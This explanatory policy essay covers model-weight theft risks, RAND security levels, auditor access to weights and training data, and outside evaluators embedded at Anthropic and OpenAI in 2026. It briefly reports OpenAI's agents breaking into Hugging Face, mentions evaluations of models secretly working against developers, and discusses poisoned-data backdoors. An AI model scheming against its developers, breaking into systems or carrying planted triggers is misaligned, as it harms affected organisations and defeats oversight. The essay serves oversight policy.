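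Limiting how much data a server can send out slows the theft of a model's weights. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and each token of output takes up four bytes. A server limited to 1,000 tokens' worth of data a second would need almost eight years to leak all the weights. But a large service might send a million tokens a second in total, and a thief who controlled all of its servers could take the weights in about three days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

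The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore informed judgements about what would probably work, and nobody has measured how often attackers steal the weights from systems at SL3 or SL4.

Logs can't rule out theft either. If an inspector finds no trace of it, that is some evidence against careless thieves but little evidence against the most skilled ones. RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain inside a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security experts said that the public never hears of most major state operations.

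### What companies have reported

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that companies don't publicly state their actual levels. The speaker adds that AI companies sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become rarer. Any copies kept this way fall short even of SL2.

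Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had applied its ASL-3 security standard to Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing network traffic. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own category, and the announcement isn't an independent test of the controls.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier framework to research ideas and methods, with 44 attack routes and another five levels. It suggests that most leading developers might already have the measures the lower levels require. This is a cautious guess about how well the industry protects ideas, and it doesn't establish any company's level for weights.

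### The case for more than black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that high-scrutiny audits need more than prompts. A finite number of prompts can prove that a fault exists but not that the model is free of faults. A developer who knows the test can also change the model's answers on it without repairing the fault. An auditor with the weights can search more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail. An auditor with the data, code and internal test results can trace a fault to its cause, and Casper and colleagues cite poisoning as a reason to give auditors access to the training data.

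Their case is strong for poisoning. For theft and denial of service, it depends almost entirely on access to logs, settings and staff.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more cautious. It points out that going beyond the black-box minimum carries more risks, and raises the question of when an auditor needs to do so. The two papers differ less than their emphasis suggests, since neither claims that prompts alone can answer every question.

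The most serious objection to inspection is that it could leak the model's weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, and some wanted the number cut to the low tens. Each auditor with a full copy makes that limit harder to meet. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that let auditors run any analysis on the weights without copying them, similar to the restricted software RAND recommends for a company's own staff. They warn that designing these interfaces is still an open problem, because some results, such as the products of weights and activations, could let someone reconstruct the weights.

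Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and dataset, and the company would then run them on the real ones. This protects the company's secrets, but the auditor has to trust that the company used the right files. A checksum of the corpus, given to a third party before training, would at least reveal later substitutions. The alternative is to bring auditors on site. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

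A secure room protects model weights better than it protects trade secrets. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, but RAND's 2026 report points out that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give away some research ideas. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators could take such information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. That seems right, although a company also gets more from its employees than from auditors.

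Inspection also takes time. Two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, and a researcher from another organisation investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Searching a pretraining corpus would involve far more material.

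### Who may look inside as of December 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and other information, and evaluate a model through an interface or other technical means, including its source code. Developers must document where their training data came from and how they selected it, but this gives the Commission much less than a searchable corpus would. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission can therefore ask about their security practices, though a written answer is weaker evidence than an attempted break-in.

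In the United States, Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits, but only from 2028. Until then, outsiders depend mostly on what AI companies offer. METR (2026) shows how little access an ordinary evaluation includes. For METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the model through an API, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its post.

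In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving it. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying assessors can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

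| Evaluator | Task | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it can interview |
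| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The model's internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these tasks, as described, is a search for poisoned data, a load test or a check on how the company stores its weights. Some evaluators might still come across a backdoor. Apollo can see checkpoints and relevant training data, and Goodfire might notice an unusual internal feature during a training run. But the "relevant" data may not include the pretraining corpus, and a team looking for a model that schemes against its developer may not test for a trigger planted by an outsider.

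OpenAI also restricts its assessors' access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the evaluations, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond the approved list. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. For theft, these gaps could matter as much as missing logs. Google searched Linwei Ding's network activity only after learning about his company, and an evaluator would often need a similar tip from staff to know where to look.

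The evaluators' independence is also open to question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will directly pay another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. METR has a stronger position at Anthropic, which can't veto its findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly challenge these redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. This arrangement would be especially hard to apply to a report on weight security, because the details that would convince readers would often also help someone steal the weights.
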